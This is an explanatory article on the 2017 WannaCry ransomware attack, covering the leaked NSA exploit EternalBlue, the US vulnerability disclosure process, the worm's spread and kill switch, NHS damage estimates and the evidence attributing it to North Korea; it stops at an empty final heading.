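# The WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 and the leaked NSA exploit EternalBlue

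## The NSA exploit, the patch and the leak

On 12 May 2017, WannaCry spread around the world through computers running Microsoft Windows, encrypting their files and demanding payment in Bitcoin for the decryption key. It appeared first in the United Kingdom and Spain. By the following Monday, Fortune (2017) put the number of locked computers at more than 200,000, with hospitals, businesses and government offices among the victims. WannaCry spread between computers using EternalBlue, a leaked attack tool that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had built for its own use.

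A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, cites estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines of code before thorough review, though only some of these weaken security. The vulnerability in this case was in the part of Windows that shares files between computers on a network, which mishandled certain messages from other machines. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to get into or take control of a computer, and EternalBlue was the NSA's exploit for this one. An exploit provides only access, and the rest of the attack depends on the software that the attacker then sends in. This is why spies could use EternalBlue for years and extortionists could use it later.

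A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, so called because the maker has known of it for zero days. The Windows flaw stopped being a zero-day when the NSA told Microsoft about it. Microsoft then wrote a patch, a software update that removes a vulnerability, but a patch protects only the machines on which somebody installs it. WannaCry combined two kinds of malicious software. It was ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment for the key, and also a worm, which spreads from computer to computer by itself. Many malicious programs are only one of the two.

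### What EternalBlue could do

EternalBlue let attackers run their own code on a distant computer over the network without its user's knowledge, which is the ability attackers prize most. They needed no password, the user did not have to open an attachment or click on a link, and success gave them full control of the machine. Many vulnerabilities give an attacker much less, such as the ability to crash a machine or to gain more privileges on one where they already have an account. EternalBlue was close to ideal for a worm because each newly infected computer could attack the next without waiting for someone to make a mistake.

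In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the research organisation GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) call exploits with these properties "elite exploits" if they also work against widely used software. EternalBlue easily met that condition because the flaw it exploited was in Windows XP, Vista, 7, 8, 8.1 and 10 and the server editions from 2003 to 2016, which together ran on most Windows computers in use.

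### From secret tool to public download

The NSA kept the vulnerability to itself for more than five years before it warned Microsoft in early 2017. During that time, the agency used EternalBlue in its spying operations.

An unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers first put a batch of NSA hacking tools online on 13 August 2016. It also tried to auction what it had but found no buyer. The NSA concluded that EternalBlue was probably among the stolen tools and warned Microsoft, but Rayne (2017), in *Minority Report*, a blog post with a timeline of the affair, could not establish whether the warning came before or after the change of president in January 2017. Microsoft delayed its regular February updates and released the patch on 14 March. On 14 April, at the start of the Easter weekend and four weeks before WannaCry struck, the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue with several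 other NSA tools, in what Rayne counts as their fifth release.

The patch was therefore 31 days old when the Shadow Brokers published the exploit and 59 days old when WannaCry struck on 12 May. WannaCry was not a zero-day attack, and EternalBlue could not get into a Windows machine that had the March update. Microsoft had made that update generally available only for the versions of Windows it still supported. Owners of older versions, such as Windows XP, had to wait until the outbreak was under way, when the company took the unusual step of issuing a free patch for them too. Many other organisations, including British hospitals, had access to the patch from March but had not installed it.

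Microsoft stated publicly that the exploits in WannaCry came from the NSA, but it is not known who the Shadow Brokers were or when and how they got the tools. They may have broken into an NSA system or had help from somebody with access to one. They may also not have been the first outsiders to have the agency's code. A Chinese hacking group called Buckeye was reportedly using NSA exploit code from March 2016, five months before the first Shadow Brokers release, most likely after finding and adapting it. If that is right, the NSA had lost exclusive use of some of its tools well before it warned anybody.

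### Should a state keep such flaws secret?

Two days after the attack, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments that stockpile vulnerabilities. In Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, he compared the loss of EternalBlue to the US military "having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen". He added that this was becoming a pattern, since vulnerabilities held by the CIA had appeared on WikiLeaks earlier that year. He called for a rule that Microsoft had proposed that February as part of a "Digital Geneva Convention", which would require governments to report vulnerabilities to the software's maker and bar them from stockpiling, selling or exploiting them. Arizona Public Radio (2017) read his post as apparent confirmation that, as many already suspected, the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw only after losing control of it.

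The missile comparison correctly conveys that the NSA lost control of a weapon, but it misleads about the consequences. Somebody who steals a missile has one missile, while anybody could copy EternalBlue once it was online. Microsoft's patch could also disarm the exploit on every machine that installed it, whereas there is no comparable way to disarm a stolen Tomahawk. Smith also had an interest in where the blame fell. He accepted that Microsoft had "the first responsibility" for dealing with such attacks, but Alex Abdo of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University objected that the company was shifting blame to the NSA for a defect in its own product.

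The timing strengthens Smith's argument. If the NSA had reported the flaw in 2012, owners of Windows machines would have had five years to install a patch instead of two months, and some versions of Windows might have received it through regular updates before Microsoft stopped supporting them. Earlier reporting would probably have left far fewer machines exposed, though it would not have protected those whose owners never install updates.

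In November 2017, Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, argued for keeping some vulnerabilities secret because the government may need them against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017). A zero-day is useful even against targets that install every patch promptly. An agency that reports every flaw it finds gives up that access and the work that went into the exploit.

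Keeping a flaw secret is risky because somebody else may find it. Debate about this risk had mostly relied on opinion, but Ablon and Bogart studied it with data. They obtained records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016 from a private source they called BUSBY, and checked how many of the underlying vulnerabilities had since become public. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average after the initial discovery. A quarter lasted no more than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years, so EternalBlue's five or more years of secrecy were not unusual.

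Ablon and Bogart's second measure was the collision rate, the share of a stockpile that other people independently discover and disclose within a given time. The rate was less than 1 percent for 90 days, about 5.7 percent for one year, and 40 percent for the full 14 years. If 5.7 percent became public every year, the share still secret after five years would be 0.943 to the fifth power, or about 75 percent, and others would know about a quarter of the stockpile. This is only a rough estimate, because Ablon and Bogart found signs that the rate was not constant.

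Both sides of the disclosure debate can use these numbers. Collisions may be rare because software contains so many vulnerabilities that two searchers seldom find the same one, in which case fixing a single flaw protects people only modestly. Or they may be rare because the flaws are very hard to find, in which case an adversary is unlikely to find this one. Either explanation favours keeping the flaw secret. Supporters of disclosure argue that the rate is still above zero, and that when the possible damage is severe, even a small chance of an enemy finding the flaw justifies disclosing and patching it. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, a commentary on the study, pointed out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws live long enough, officials who weigh each case in good faith will seldom vote to disclose, which is awkward for reformers.

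Ablon (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a slide presentation of the same research, cautioned that the study compared a private collection with public information, although comparing several private collections would have been ideal. If a foreign intelligence service had found one of the BUSBY flaws and kept it secret, the study would not have counted a collision. The overlap between rival states' stockpiles, which is what a government most needs to know, could therefore be higher or lower than 5.7 percent a year.

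The Shadow Brokers published a finished exploit that somebody had taken from the NSA, rather than rediscovering the flaw in Windows themselves. A low collision rate does not reduce the risk of such a theft. Keeping a vulnerability secret for longer gives more time for the exploit to be stolen and leaves more unpatched machines exposed if it is. To justify keeping a vulnerability like this one, an agency would need to estimate how likely it is to lose the exploit, and the RAND study includes no such estimate. The disclosures of 2016 and 2017 suggest that the likelihood was not small.

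### How the United States decides

The US government has had a formal procedure for these decisions since 2010, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" here means the competing interests of the agencies that attack computers and those that defend them. According to *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, an article in the cybersecurity newsletter Zero Day, officials kept the process secret until 2014, when they revealed it to rebut a press report that the NSA had known for two years about Heartbleed, a grave flaw in encryption software used by websites. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told the newsletter that in the first years only the NSA was reviewing the flaws it found, and that it did so internally, without bringing them to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy.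 So by 2012, when the NSA already had the EternalBlue flaw, the process meant to weigh the public's interest in a patch was barely working.

An agency that finds a zero-day sends a description to the secretariat of the process with a recommendation to disclose or withhold. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, and they have five days to answer. If they cannot agree, they vote. If the decision is to disclose, the agency must do so within seven business days. A decision to withhold comes up for review every year, or sooner if the government learns that criminals or foreign states are exploiting the flaw. Some vulnerabilities never enter the process, including those an agency has bought under a non-disclosure agreement and those a foreign government has shared under a memorandum of understanding.

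A lawsuit forced the government to release the original charter in 2016. On 15 November 2017, six months after WannaCry, the White House voluntarily published a revised version. The Washington Times (2017) linked the decision to growing concern about classified hacking tools that the government had lost control of. The new charter put the National Security Council in charge. It gives priority to the public's interest and the security of critical systems unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. This wording favours disclosure, but the same agencies as before weigh the competing interests.

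It is hard to tell from outside how they do it. Officials used to say that the government discloses more than 90 percent of the vulnerabilities it reviews, but they did not give the underlying numbers. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US spy agencies, has since released figures for a single year. Its *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* lists 39 vulnerabilities disclosed in fiscal 2023, ten of them reconsiderations from earlier years. It does not include the number withheld, so the 90 percent claim still cannot be checked. ODNI also does not know how many of the 39 were patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

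The ten reconsidered flaws are the most revealing part of the figures because they show that the government held vulnerabilities for a year or more and then changed its mind. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that each earlier review must have found the risk too low to justify disclosing them. She doubts that anyone can judge that risk reliably, because even software makers struggle to find out where other companies have built their code into medical devices or bank machines.

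The duty to report to Congress is law, but the rest of the process is policy, which a president can change as long as the administration informs the intelligence committees. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, told the newsletter that he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies keep a flaw secret unless there is a reason to disclose it. By September 2026, *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) had called for changes to the process because AI systems were about to uncover so many vulnerabilities.

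The government has meanwhile set up a second channel to get flaws fixed. An executive order of June 2026 called for a clearinghouse in which AI companies, software makers and operators of critical infrastructure would cooperate to find and patch vulnerabilities. The White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle, with a role for the NSA. *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (Mayer Brown, 2026) lists questions the announcement left open, including whether the programme will pass on every vulnerability it finds in the same way and how long participants may keep findings among themselves. Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

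## How the worm spread and why registering a domain stopped it

WannaCry's creators used EternalBlue to break into other people's computers and built the rest of the attack around it. *WannaCry Aftershock*, Mackenzie's study for the security company Sophos, divides the program into three parts: the worm, the ransomware and the kill switch. The kill switch was a short check near the start of the code that stopped the program if a certain web domain answered. Nobody owned that domain on the morning of 12 May, so the program kept running.

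### One infection, step by step

On a newly infected computer, WannaCry first tried to open a web page at the domain. If it got no answer, it installed itself as a Windows service, a background program that starts whenever the computer does. Lee, Mercer and colleagues, who analysed the code for the network company Cisco, found that this service ran two searches at once for machines that accepted connections on port 445, which Windows uses for file sharing. One search tried every address on the computer's own network, which spread the worm within an organisation. The other tried random addresses across the internet, which carried the worm to new organisations.

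When a machine accepted the connection, the worm tried EternalBlue on it. The exploit corrupts the target's memory and sometimes fails, even on an unpatched machine. According to Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), an analysis by the security firm that came to control the domain, the worm stopped trying an address after five attempts. If the exploit succeeded, the worm installed DoublePulsar, a backdoor from the same Shadow Brokers release that lets an attacker run more software on the machine. It then used the backdoor to load and start a new copy of WannaCry, which began by checking the domain.

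Meanwhile the ransomware encrypted documents, pictures and databases on the computer's disks and any shared network drives. Ullrich (2017) explains in *WannaCry/WannaCrypt Ransomware Summary* that the program encrypted each file with a separate key, then encrypted those keys with a public key it had generated for that computer. It also encrypted the private key needed to unlock them, so that nobody could read it without a key the attackers held. It did all this without contacting a server. WannaCry also deleted the backup copies that Windows keeps automatically. It then displayed a note demanding $300 in bitcoin, rising to $600 after a few days, and threatening to delete the files after a week.

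The encryption had a weakness because the prime numbers used to calculate the private key could remain in the computer's memory until it was restarted or other data overwrote them. A French researcher wrote a tool called WannaKey that recovered these numbers on Windows XP, and a successor called Wanakiwi did the same on Windows 7. Neither tool worked if the victim had already restarted the computer.

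### Why it needed no phishing email

WannaCry could enter a network through a single machine with port 445 open to the internet. Researchers at first assumed that it had arrived through malicious attachments or links in emails, as ransomware usually did. But Sophos (2017) found no trace of an email program in the infections it investigated, only a compromised Windows file-sharing driver. IBM searched more than a billion spam emails and found no WannaCry. Ullrich mentioned reports of infected attachments but noted that nobody had published one. An email could still have brought the worm into a particular network.

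Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher at Kryptos Logic, suspected on the afternoon of the attack that the ransomware was not spreading just through users clicking on malicious links or attachments, because hospitals across the UK were reporting it at the same time.

### How Hutchins stopped it

Hutchins described what happened the next day in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), a post on the blog he writes as MalwareTech. He was on holiday and had been out to lunch when the attack took hold. He got a copy of WannaCry from a fellow researcher, ran it on an isolated test machine and saw that it contacted an unregistered domain. He promptly registered the domain, which cost £8.50 according to TechCentral.

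Many malicious programs contact a domain to receive instructions from the criminals who run them. A researcher who registers such a domain can point it at a sinkhole, a server that collects the incoming connections, and so find out how many machines are infected and where. Hutchins did this routinely and had registered several thousand of these domains in the previous year. He expected the WannaCry domain to let him track the outbreak and help warn victims.

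WannaCry checked whether the domain responded rather than using it to receive orders. Its code requested a page from the domain and continued only if the request failed. Until Hutchins registered the domain, the request failed on ordinary computers. Once his sinkhole answered, the request succeeded and the program exited before encrypting files or looking for new targets.

Hutchins did not know this at first. A colleague who looked at the code told him that the registration had triggered the encryption, which caused some panic, while Darien Huss of the security firm Proofpoint reported on Twitter that it had stopped the malware. Hutchins settled the matter by running the program twice more on his test machine. The first time, nothing happened. He then changed only the machine's settings so that it could not reach the domain, and the program encrypted its files.

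The earliest evidence of the worm that Sophos cites is a computer in south-east Asia contacting the domain at 07:44 UTC. Sources usually put the domain's registration at 15:03 UTC, 7 hours and 19 minutes later. Lee and colleagues report requests to the domain from 07:24, which would add 20 minutes to that interval.

In *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, an article for the security publication Virus Bulletin, Grooten (2017) argues that somebody was bound to register the domain because the practice is so common. If he is right, Hutchins stopped the worm some hours sooner than someone else would have, though WannaCry was spreading so fast that many more victims could have lost their files in even a few more hours.

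### What the registration did not do

Registering the domain did not restore any files or, as Recorded Future noted, help victims who were already infected. It also did not help computers that could not reach the domain. Administrators normally block any domain that malware contacts, but as DomainTools explained, blocking this one let the encryption go ahead. Ullrich advised organisations to make sure their computers could reach the domain without going through a proxy (an intermediate server common in large organisations), or to set up an internal server that answered in the domain's place.

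Registering the domain did not stop the worm from copying itself. WannaCry broke into a computer first and checked the domain only once it was running there. Machines where the worm was already active, or that could not reach the domain, therefore kept infecting others. Most of the new copies exited harmlessly, often without the owners noticing. In one organisation, Kryptos Logic saw a single infection on 18 May lead to nearly 150,000 contacts with the domain by 25 May, and guessed that at least 15,000 computers were involved. Nextgov's *3 Lessons Agencies Need to Learn from WannaCry* (2017) reports about 275,000 attempts to infect one US hospital on 8 and 9 June.

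All these computers depended on one web address. If the sinkhole had gone offline, the check would have failed and new infections would again have encrypted files. Attackers tried to force the server offline by repeatedly flooding it with traffic, some of it from Mirai, a network of hijacked devices that had disrupted Netflix and other major websites in 2016. Kryptos Logic kept the server running, and on 22 May Hutchins moved the domain to a cached version of the site that could handle much more traffic.

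Only a patch fixed the vulnerability the worm used. Microsoft had prepared emergency patches for Windows XP, Windows 8 and Windows Server 2003 in February, but until the outbreak it supplied them only to customers who paid for extended support. These patches probably prevented few WannaCry infections. When Kryptos Logic attacked XP machines with the worm, they crashed or stayed uninfected, although Sophos had at first listed the continued use of XP among the reasons for the rapid spread. Mackenzie found that more than 97 percent of detections during the outbreak came from Windows 7, which the March patch covered. The emergency patches did protect old machines against anyone who might exploit the same vulnerability more skilfully, but patching a computer that was already infected did not stop the worm from attacking others.

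### Why the check was there

Hutchins thought the check was a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis. Researchers often run malware in a sandbox, an isolated test system, and some sandboxes answer every web request so that the malware appears to be online. An answer from an unregistered domain therefore suggests a sandbox, and malware that gets one can quit before revealing what it does. The Necurs trojan looks up five random domains and exits if all of them return the same address. Every copy of WannaCry used the same domain, so registering it made every computer that could reach that domain look like a sandbox.

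The main alternative is that the worm's creators wanted a way to stop it if it got out of hand. Mackenzie considers this possible but less likely than the sandbox explanation. The creators never registered the domain while the worm was spreading around the world, although they may have been happy to let it spread. DomainTools also suggested that the behaviour might have been a bug.

Grooten finds neither of the two main explanations satisfactory, because malware writers know that researchers quickly register such domains and there are better ways to detect a sandbox or build an off switch. This objection is weaker if WannaCry's developers were careless, as their handling of the ransom payments suggests.

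Some people suspected Hutchins of planting the check himself, largely because he had found the domain so quickly. The suspicion grew after the FBI arrested him in August 2017 over an unrelated banking trojan called Kronos. But scrapbird, in *On why MalwareTech was the first to find the WannaCry killswitch*, showed that a later version had a domain in the same place, and that it was visible in the program's text, network traffic and main function. Any analyst who ran the program could have found it within minutes.

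### Later versions

Hutchins warned in his first post that the attackers could remove the check and try again. New versions appeared that weekend. On 14 May the researcher Matt Suiche registered the domain that one of them used, and he reported on his blog, msuiche, that this had stopped about 10,000 machines in 76 countries from spreading it. The next day, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) announced the registration of another version's domain, which was receiving one connection per second. Kryptos Logic suspected that somebody with basic skills had edited the original file, and wondered why anyone who wanted to cause damage would change the domain instead of deleting the check.

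Somebody had deleted the kill switch from a version of WannaCry that researchers at the security company Kaspersky found on 14 May on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for analysis. The archive containing its encryption software was corrupt, so this version could spread but not encrypt anything.

Versions like this later became far more common than the original. In the last three months of 2018, Sophos's products recorded 5.1 million attempts to install WannaCry on its customers' computers, using 12,481 different files. The original file appeared only 40 times. Mackenzie obtained 2,725 of the files, which accounted for 97.8 percent of the attempts, and found that every one bypassed the kill switch and had a corrupt archive. The most common was the file from VirusTotal. These versions can keep spreading because they bypass the kill switch, and owners have little reason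 to remove them because they encrypt nothing. They also gave some protection against the original, because WannaCry skips computers that already have a copy.

The original had not died out, though. Jamie Hankins, who registered the domain with Hutchins, said that the kill switch prevented about 60 million activations of the ransomware in June 2019 alone. That is far more than Sophos's 40 sightings, but Sophos saw only attacks on its own customers, while the domain received connections from everywhere, including repeated ones from the same machines.

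In August 2018 a WannaCry variant spread to about 10,000 machines at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which had to temporarily shut down several factories. Hutchins wrote in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that anyone who puts an empty server on the internet and listens on the ports attackers commonly use will still see WannaCry.

### How many computers it reached

Published counts range from 200,000 to 16 million, mainly because they measure different things. The lower figures are estimates of the computers that WannaCry damaged. Early press reports gave more than 200,000 in 150 countries, and one put the total at 230,000 within a day. By June, Davis's *WannaCry hackers just getting started, former federal CISO says* gave a conservative estimate of about 300,000 in some 150 countries. Kryptos Logic estimated that the worm had encrypted files on a few hundred thousand machines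 before the domain was registered. But the firm suspected that the figure of 200,000 came from its own sinkhole data. If so, newspapers were counting computers that had contacted the domain as computers with encrypted files, even though the kill switch had protected many of them.

The higher figures include machines that the worm entered without encrypting anything. MalwareTech (2017), in *Note on WannaCrypt Infection Count Accuracy*, counted 416,989 connections to the sinkhole by 19 May, leaving out web browsers because thousands of curious people had clicked on links to the domain. After about two weeks, Kryptos Logic had identified some 727,000 internet addresses as likely victims. Counting addresses can understate the number of computers, because a whole company may share one address, or overstate it, because a single computer may change its address repeatedly. Allowing for this, the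 firm estimated that the worm had entered 2 to 3 million machines without encrypting them. Its estimate of 14 to 16 million covers infections and reinfections, so the same unpatched computer may be counted many times.

In 2026 Hutchins wrote that WannaCry had reached 3 to 16 million computers and encrypted a couple of hundred thousand. The top of his range matches the Kryptos Logic estimate that includes reinfections, so the number of separate computers was probably well below 16 million. Davis reports that Kryptos Logic's chief executive, Salim Neino, told Congress in June 2017 that WannaCry had struck 1 to 2 million computers. But Health Data Management's *WannaCry infected more systems globally than initially reported* quotes him as estimating in the same testimony that the attempts blocked by then could have affected 10 to 15 million separate systems. A few million is a reasonable estimate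 of the computers reached, but no count establishes the number precisely.

### Why the ransom scheme failed

The attackers earned very little for an outbreak of this size. Their bitcoin accounts had received 92 payments by the Saturday and 253 by the following Tuesday evening, according to Sophos. By 14 June the total was 327 payments worth about $130,000. If WannaCry encrypted 200,000 computers, the attackers received roughly one payment for every 600. They would have collected $60 million if victims had paid the initial $300 for every computer.

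Victims had little reason to pay, because the attackers had no reliable way to tell who had paid and should receive a key. WannaCry directed all of its thousands of victims to the same three bitcoin addresses, and bitcoin payments are public but do not include the payer's name. The attackers could have solved this by giving each victim a separate address. Mackenzie says they neither monitored the payments nor provided a tool to decrypt the files. Security experts quickly advised victims not to pay, since nobody had reported getting files back, but a few victims were still sending money more than two years later.

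## What the attack cost and why North Korea is blamed

WannaCry did damage far greater than the small sum it collected in ransom. The best records of the damage come from the National Health Service (NHS) in England, a prominent victim though not a deliberate target. According to *Investigation* (2018) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, the attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other NHS services. WannaCry locked staff at 34 of these trusts out of computers or equipment. The other 46 did not report an infection, but many had shut down email and other systems as a precaution, or relied on data from an infected trust. The worm also infected 595 GP (family doctor) practices and eight other organisations.

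The National Audit Office originally reported that 81 trusts were disrupted, and its website still gives that figure. The original count listed 37 trusts as infected, but NHS England later reclassified three of them as disrupted only.

Staff at infected trusts could not open patient records or send test results to GPs. The worm got into 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1 percent of the NHS total, and hospitals disconnected others to protect them. Many staff went back to pen and paper, and with email down they shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones. Five hospitals diverted ambulances: the Royal London, Broomfield in Essex, Lister in Hertfordshire, Basingstoke and West Cumberland. Broomfield and Lister were still diverting them the following Tuesday.

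NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments between 12 and 18 May, excluding follow-ups. It estimated a total of about 19,500 by assuming the usual ratio of follow-up to first appointments. Nobody counted the cancelled GP appointments or the patients whom ambulances took elsewhere. At least 139 people had an urgent appointment for suspected cancer cancelled.

### Deaths and costs in the hospital records

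Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, used daily figures from hospital records to measure the disruption at all but the smallest English trusts, covering April to June 2017. They compared the change at infected trusts during the week of the attack with the change at uninfected ones. This method, called difference-in-differences, accounts for lasting differences between hospitals and for anything that affected all of them that week.

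Infected trusts admitted about 6 percent fewer patients a day, with emergency admissions down 4 percent and planned ones down 9 percent. Visits to their accident and emergency (A&E) departments fell by 6 percent. They also cancelled about 13,500 more outpatient appointments than expected. This figure is below NHS England's estimate, but it covers only the infected trusts. Across England as a whole, hospital activity did not fall significantly, because other hospitals took in many of the patients.

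Ghafur and colleagues found no difference in A&E deaths, but the test was weak because a typical trust records only about 0.3 such deaths a day. The confidence interval ran from 0.1 fewer to 0.1 more, which would allow for roughly 20 extra deaths over a week at all the infected A&E departments. The measure also misses anyone who died on a ward or after a delayed diagnosis. No trust reported harm to a patient, though staff whose computers were down could not have used them to file incident reports.

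*Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, a study of NHS hospitals in several years, found an association between the attack and a higher mortality index in 2017. The attack was probably not the cause. One week of disruption is unlikely to raise a whole year's deaths noticeably, and the infected trusts may have differed from the rest in ways the study did not adjust for.

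Ghafur and colleagues valued the lost activity at £5.9 million, with a confidence interval of £3.6 million to £8.2 million. They priced each missing admission or visit at the standard NHS rate, such as £1,970 for an emergency admission. The health department estimated the cost at about £92 million. Most of the difference is the cost of IT work, which Ghafur and colleagues left out. The department included £73 million for recovering data and restoring systems after the attack and £0.5 million for extra IT support during it.

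The remaining £19 million was for lost activity. The department got this figure by assuming that the attack disrupted 1 percent of all NHS services, including GPs. Ghafur and colleagues measured the actual fall in activity, but only in hospitals and other secondary care. Their £5.9 million is the better estimate of lost hospital care, but it is clearly too low as a total. Barts Health, which runs the Royal London, put its own losses at £4.8 million, including the cost of digital experts.

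### Why the NHS was exposed

The NHS had several warnings before the attack. In 2014 the Department of Health and the Cabinet Office told trusts that they needed "robust plans" to move off old software such as Windows XP by April 2015. In July 2016 two official reviews warned that cyber attacks could cut off access to patient records. The department did not publish its formal response to the reviews until July 2017, two months after WannaCry. NHS Digital, the service's IT body, sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April 2017 asking trusts to install Microsoft's March patch.

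Nobody checked whether they had done so. NHS Digital could not force a trust to act, and its security inspections were voluntary. By the day of the attack it had inspected 88 trusts, and none had passed. Amyas Morse, the head of the National Audit Office, called WannaCry "a relatively unsophisticated attack" that the NHS could have prevented by following basic good practice in IT security. Every infected organisation had Windows machines that lacked the patch or were too old for Microsoft to support. Even without the patch, trusts could have protected themselves by managing the firewalls between their networks and the internet.

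Windows XP, which many people blamed, ran on only about 5 percent of NHS computers and equipment. NHS Digital told the auditors that most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which a patch was available. Kaspersky found that Windows 7 accounted for about 98 percent of affected machines worldwide. Since the worm tended to crash XP machines instead of infecting them, replacing every copy of XP would have left the NHS almost as exposed to WannaCry.

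Hospitals have trouble installing updates quickly. Some MRI scanners have Windows XP built in, and trusts have to rely on the suppliers to update them. NHS England and NHS Digital found that the suppliers' support was often poor. A trust can disconnect such a scanner from the network, but staff may then have to move the results by hand. Trusts that have merged may be running many versions of Windows. This may be one reason 23 of the 34 infected trusts employed more staff than the median.

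NHS Digital attributed the failure to patch so many ordinary Windows 7 computers for two months to a lack of understanding. Trusts generally had not seen cyber security as a risk to patients, and they overestimated how ready they were. Luck also affected which trusts were infected, so those that escaped had not necessarily been more careful. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in the north, the Midlands and the east of England. NHS England believes that the worm reached those regions earlier in the day, before Hutchins registered the domain.

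### The worldwide cost

Large victims elsewhere included Telefónica in Spain, Renault in France, Germany's national railway, FedEx in the United States and Russia's interior ministry. Halstead and Righetti found no rigorous estimate of the total damage and made two of their own.

They based the higher estimate on NotPetya, the destructive worm of June 2017. They put its total damage at $10 billion, the number of infected computers at 664,000, and the cost per infection at about $17,000. Multiplying that by 230,000 WannaCry infections gives $3.9 billion, which they round to $4 billion. Dividing their rounded inputs, $10 billion by 664,000, gives only about $15,000 per infection, or about $3.5 billion for WannaCry. The discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. The figure of 664,000, for example, rests on an anonymous expert's estimate of infections in Ukraine.

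Halstead and Righetti call this an upper bound because NotPetya did more harm to each computer. It made the whole disk unusable, while WannaCry mainly encrypted data files, some of which victims could recover. WannaCry therefore probably cost less per infection, but the total also depends on the number of infections. Some estimates put that number at 300,000, for which the same method gives about $5 billion.

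Their best guess for the worldwide cost is about $1 billion. They scaled up the £5.9 million from Ghafur and colleagues to the whole NHS and then to the world, using assumptions they have little confidence in. They also calculated that if the world economy had suffered in proportion to the NHS, the damage would have been $4.4 billion based on the £5.9 million figure, or $68 billion based on the health department's £92 million. Even $4.4 billion is probably too high, since the NHS was one of the most prominent victims.

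Other estimates have less support. In *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy*, which the US Department of Justice issued to the press in September 2018, Assistant Attorney General John Demers put the damage at "hundreds of millions, if not billions" of dollars but gave no calculation. Estimates for earlier worms are no better. At a congressional hearing in 2003, damage figures for the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

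Halstead and Righetti's estimate that the attack cost $1 billion to $4 billion is the most credible available, but only as an order of magnitude. Even $1 billion would be about 7,000 times the roughly $140,000 the attackers had collected by August 2017.

### The evidence against North Korea

Suspicion fell on North Korea within days. Neel Mehta, a researcher at Google, noticed that a WannaCry sample from February 2017 shared code with a 2015 program from the Lazarus Group. The Lazarus Group is the security industry's name for the hackers who attacked Sony Pictures in 2014 and stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. Vice's *Snippet of WannaCry ransomware linked to suspected North Korean malware* reported, however, that the shared code was not in the version that had just spread around the world.

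The security company Symantec had also found links to Lazarus, but at first called them "weak connections", according to IBTimes UK's *North Korea 'linked' to global WannaCry cyberattacks by shared malware code*. A week later, Symantec's *WannaCry ransomware attacks show strong links to Lazarus group* called it "highly likely" that Lazarus was responsible, because the earlier WannaCry attacks used many of the same tools and servers as Lazarus. Symantec added that the technical evidence could not establish whether a particular state was behind the attacks, which it thought looked more like ordinary cybercrime.

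Britain's security minister, Ben Wallace, blamed North Korea in October 2017, and the White House and the British Foreign Office did so in December. Much of the evidence became public only in September 2018, with the US Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2018) against Park Jin Hyok. He was a programmer at Chosun Expo, which prosecutors describe as a front company linked to North Korean military intelligence. Nathan Shields, the FBI agent who swore to the complaint, argued that the same people had written every version of WannaCry and that they were the Lazarus hackers.

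Before May 2017, WannaCry had appeared in two versions, one in February and one in March and April. Both infected few computers because they needed stolen passwords to spread within a network. Most of their components were nearly identical to those of the May version. Shields found no sign that anyone had published the source code. Without it, an outsider would have struggled to make the improvements in each new version.

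Other evidence links the spring version to the May version. The ransom notes in both listed "Messi" as their author. Somebody spent 156 minutes editing the earlier note but only four on the later one, which suggests the second was adapted from the first. In July and August 2017, whoever moved the ransom money from the two versions apparently used the same test release of Tor, a tool for anonymous browsing, and converted the bitcoin into Monero, another cryptocurrency.

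One of the strongest links to Lazarus is a table of data in the February version that helped disguise its communications as ordinary encrypted web traffic. Investigators found an identical table in malware recovered from Sony Pictures and two Asian banks. They also found shared infrastructure. A program that spread the spring version took its orders from a computer in Saudi Arabia that the Lazarus hackers had had access to since April 2015. In August 2015 the hackers used that computer to create an email account, from which they sent malicious messages to banks in Bangladesh.

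On five days between 23 April and 12 May, someone at a North Korean internet address that the hackers used visited the blog of a researcher who was reconstructing EternalBlue. The researcher's company, RiskSense, published code for the exploit on 9 May, and the security firm BAE Systems concluded that WannaCry's creators had probably copied part of that code.

The Korean font and time-zone traces are much weaker evidence. The ransom notes came from a computer with Korean fonts, whose clock may have been set nine hours ahead of Coordinated Universal Time. That matches South Korea, while North Korea had moved its clocks back by half an hour in August 2015. The mismatch does not rule out North Korea, because a North Korean user could have kept the old setting or been working abroad. But neither trace is enough to tell whether the user was North or South Korean, and anyone could fake them.

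### Doubts about the attribution

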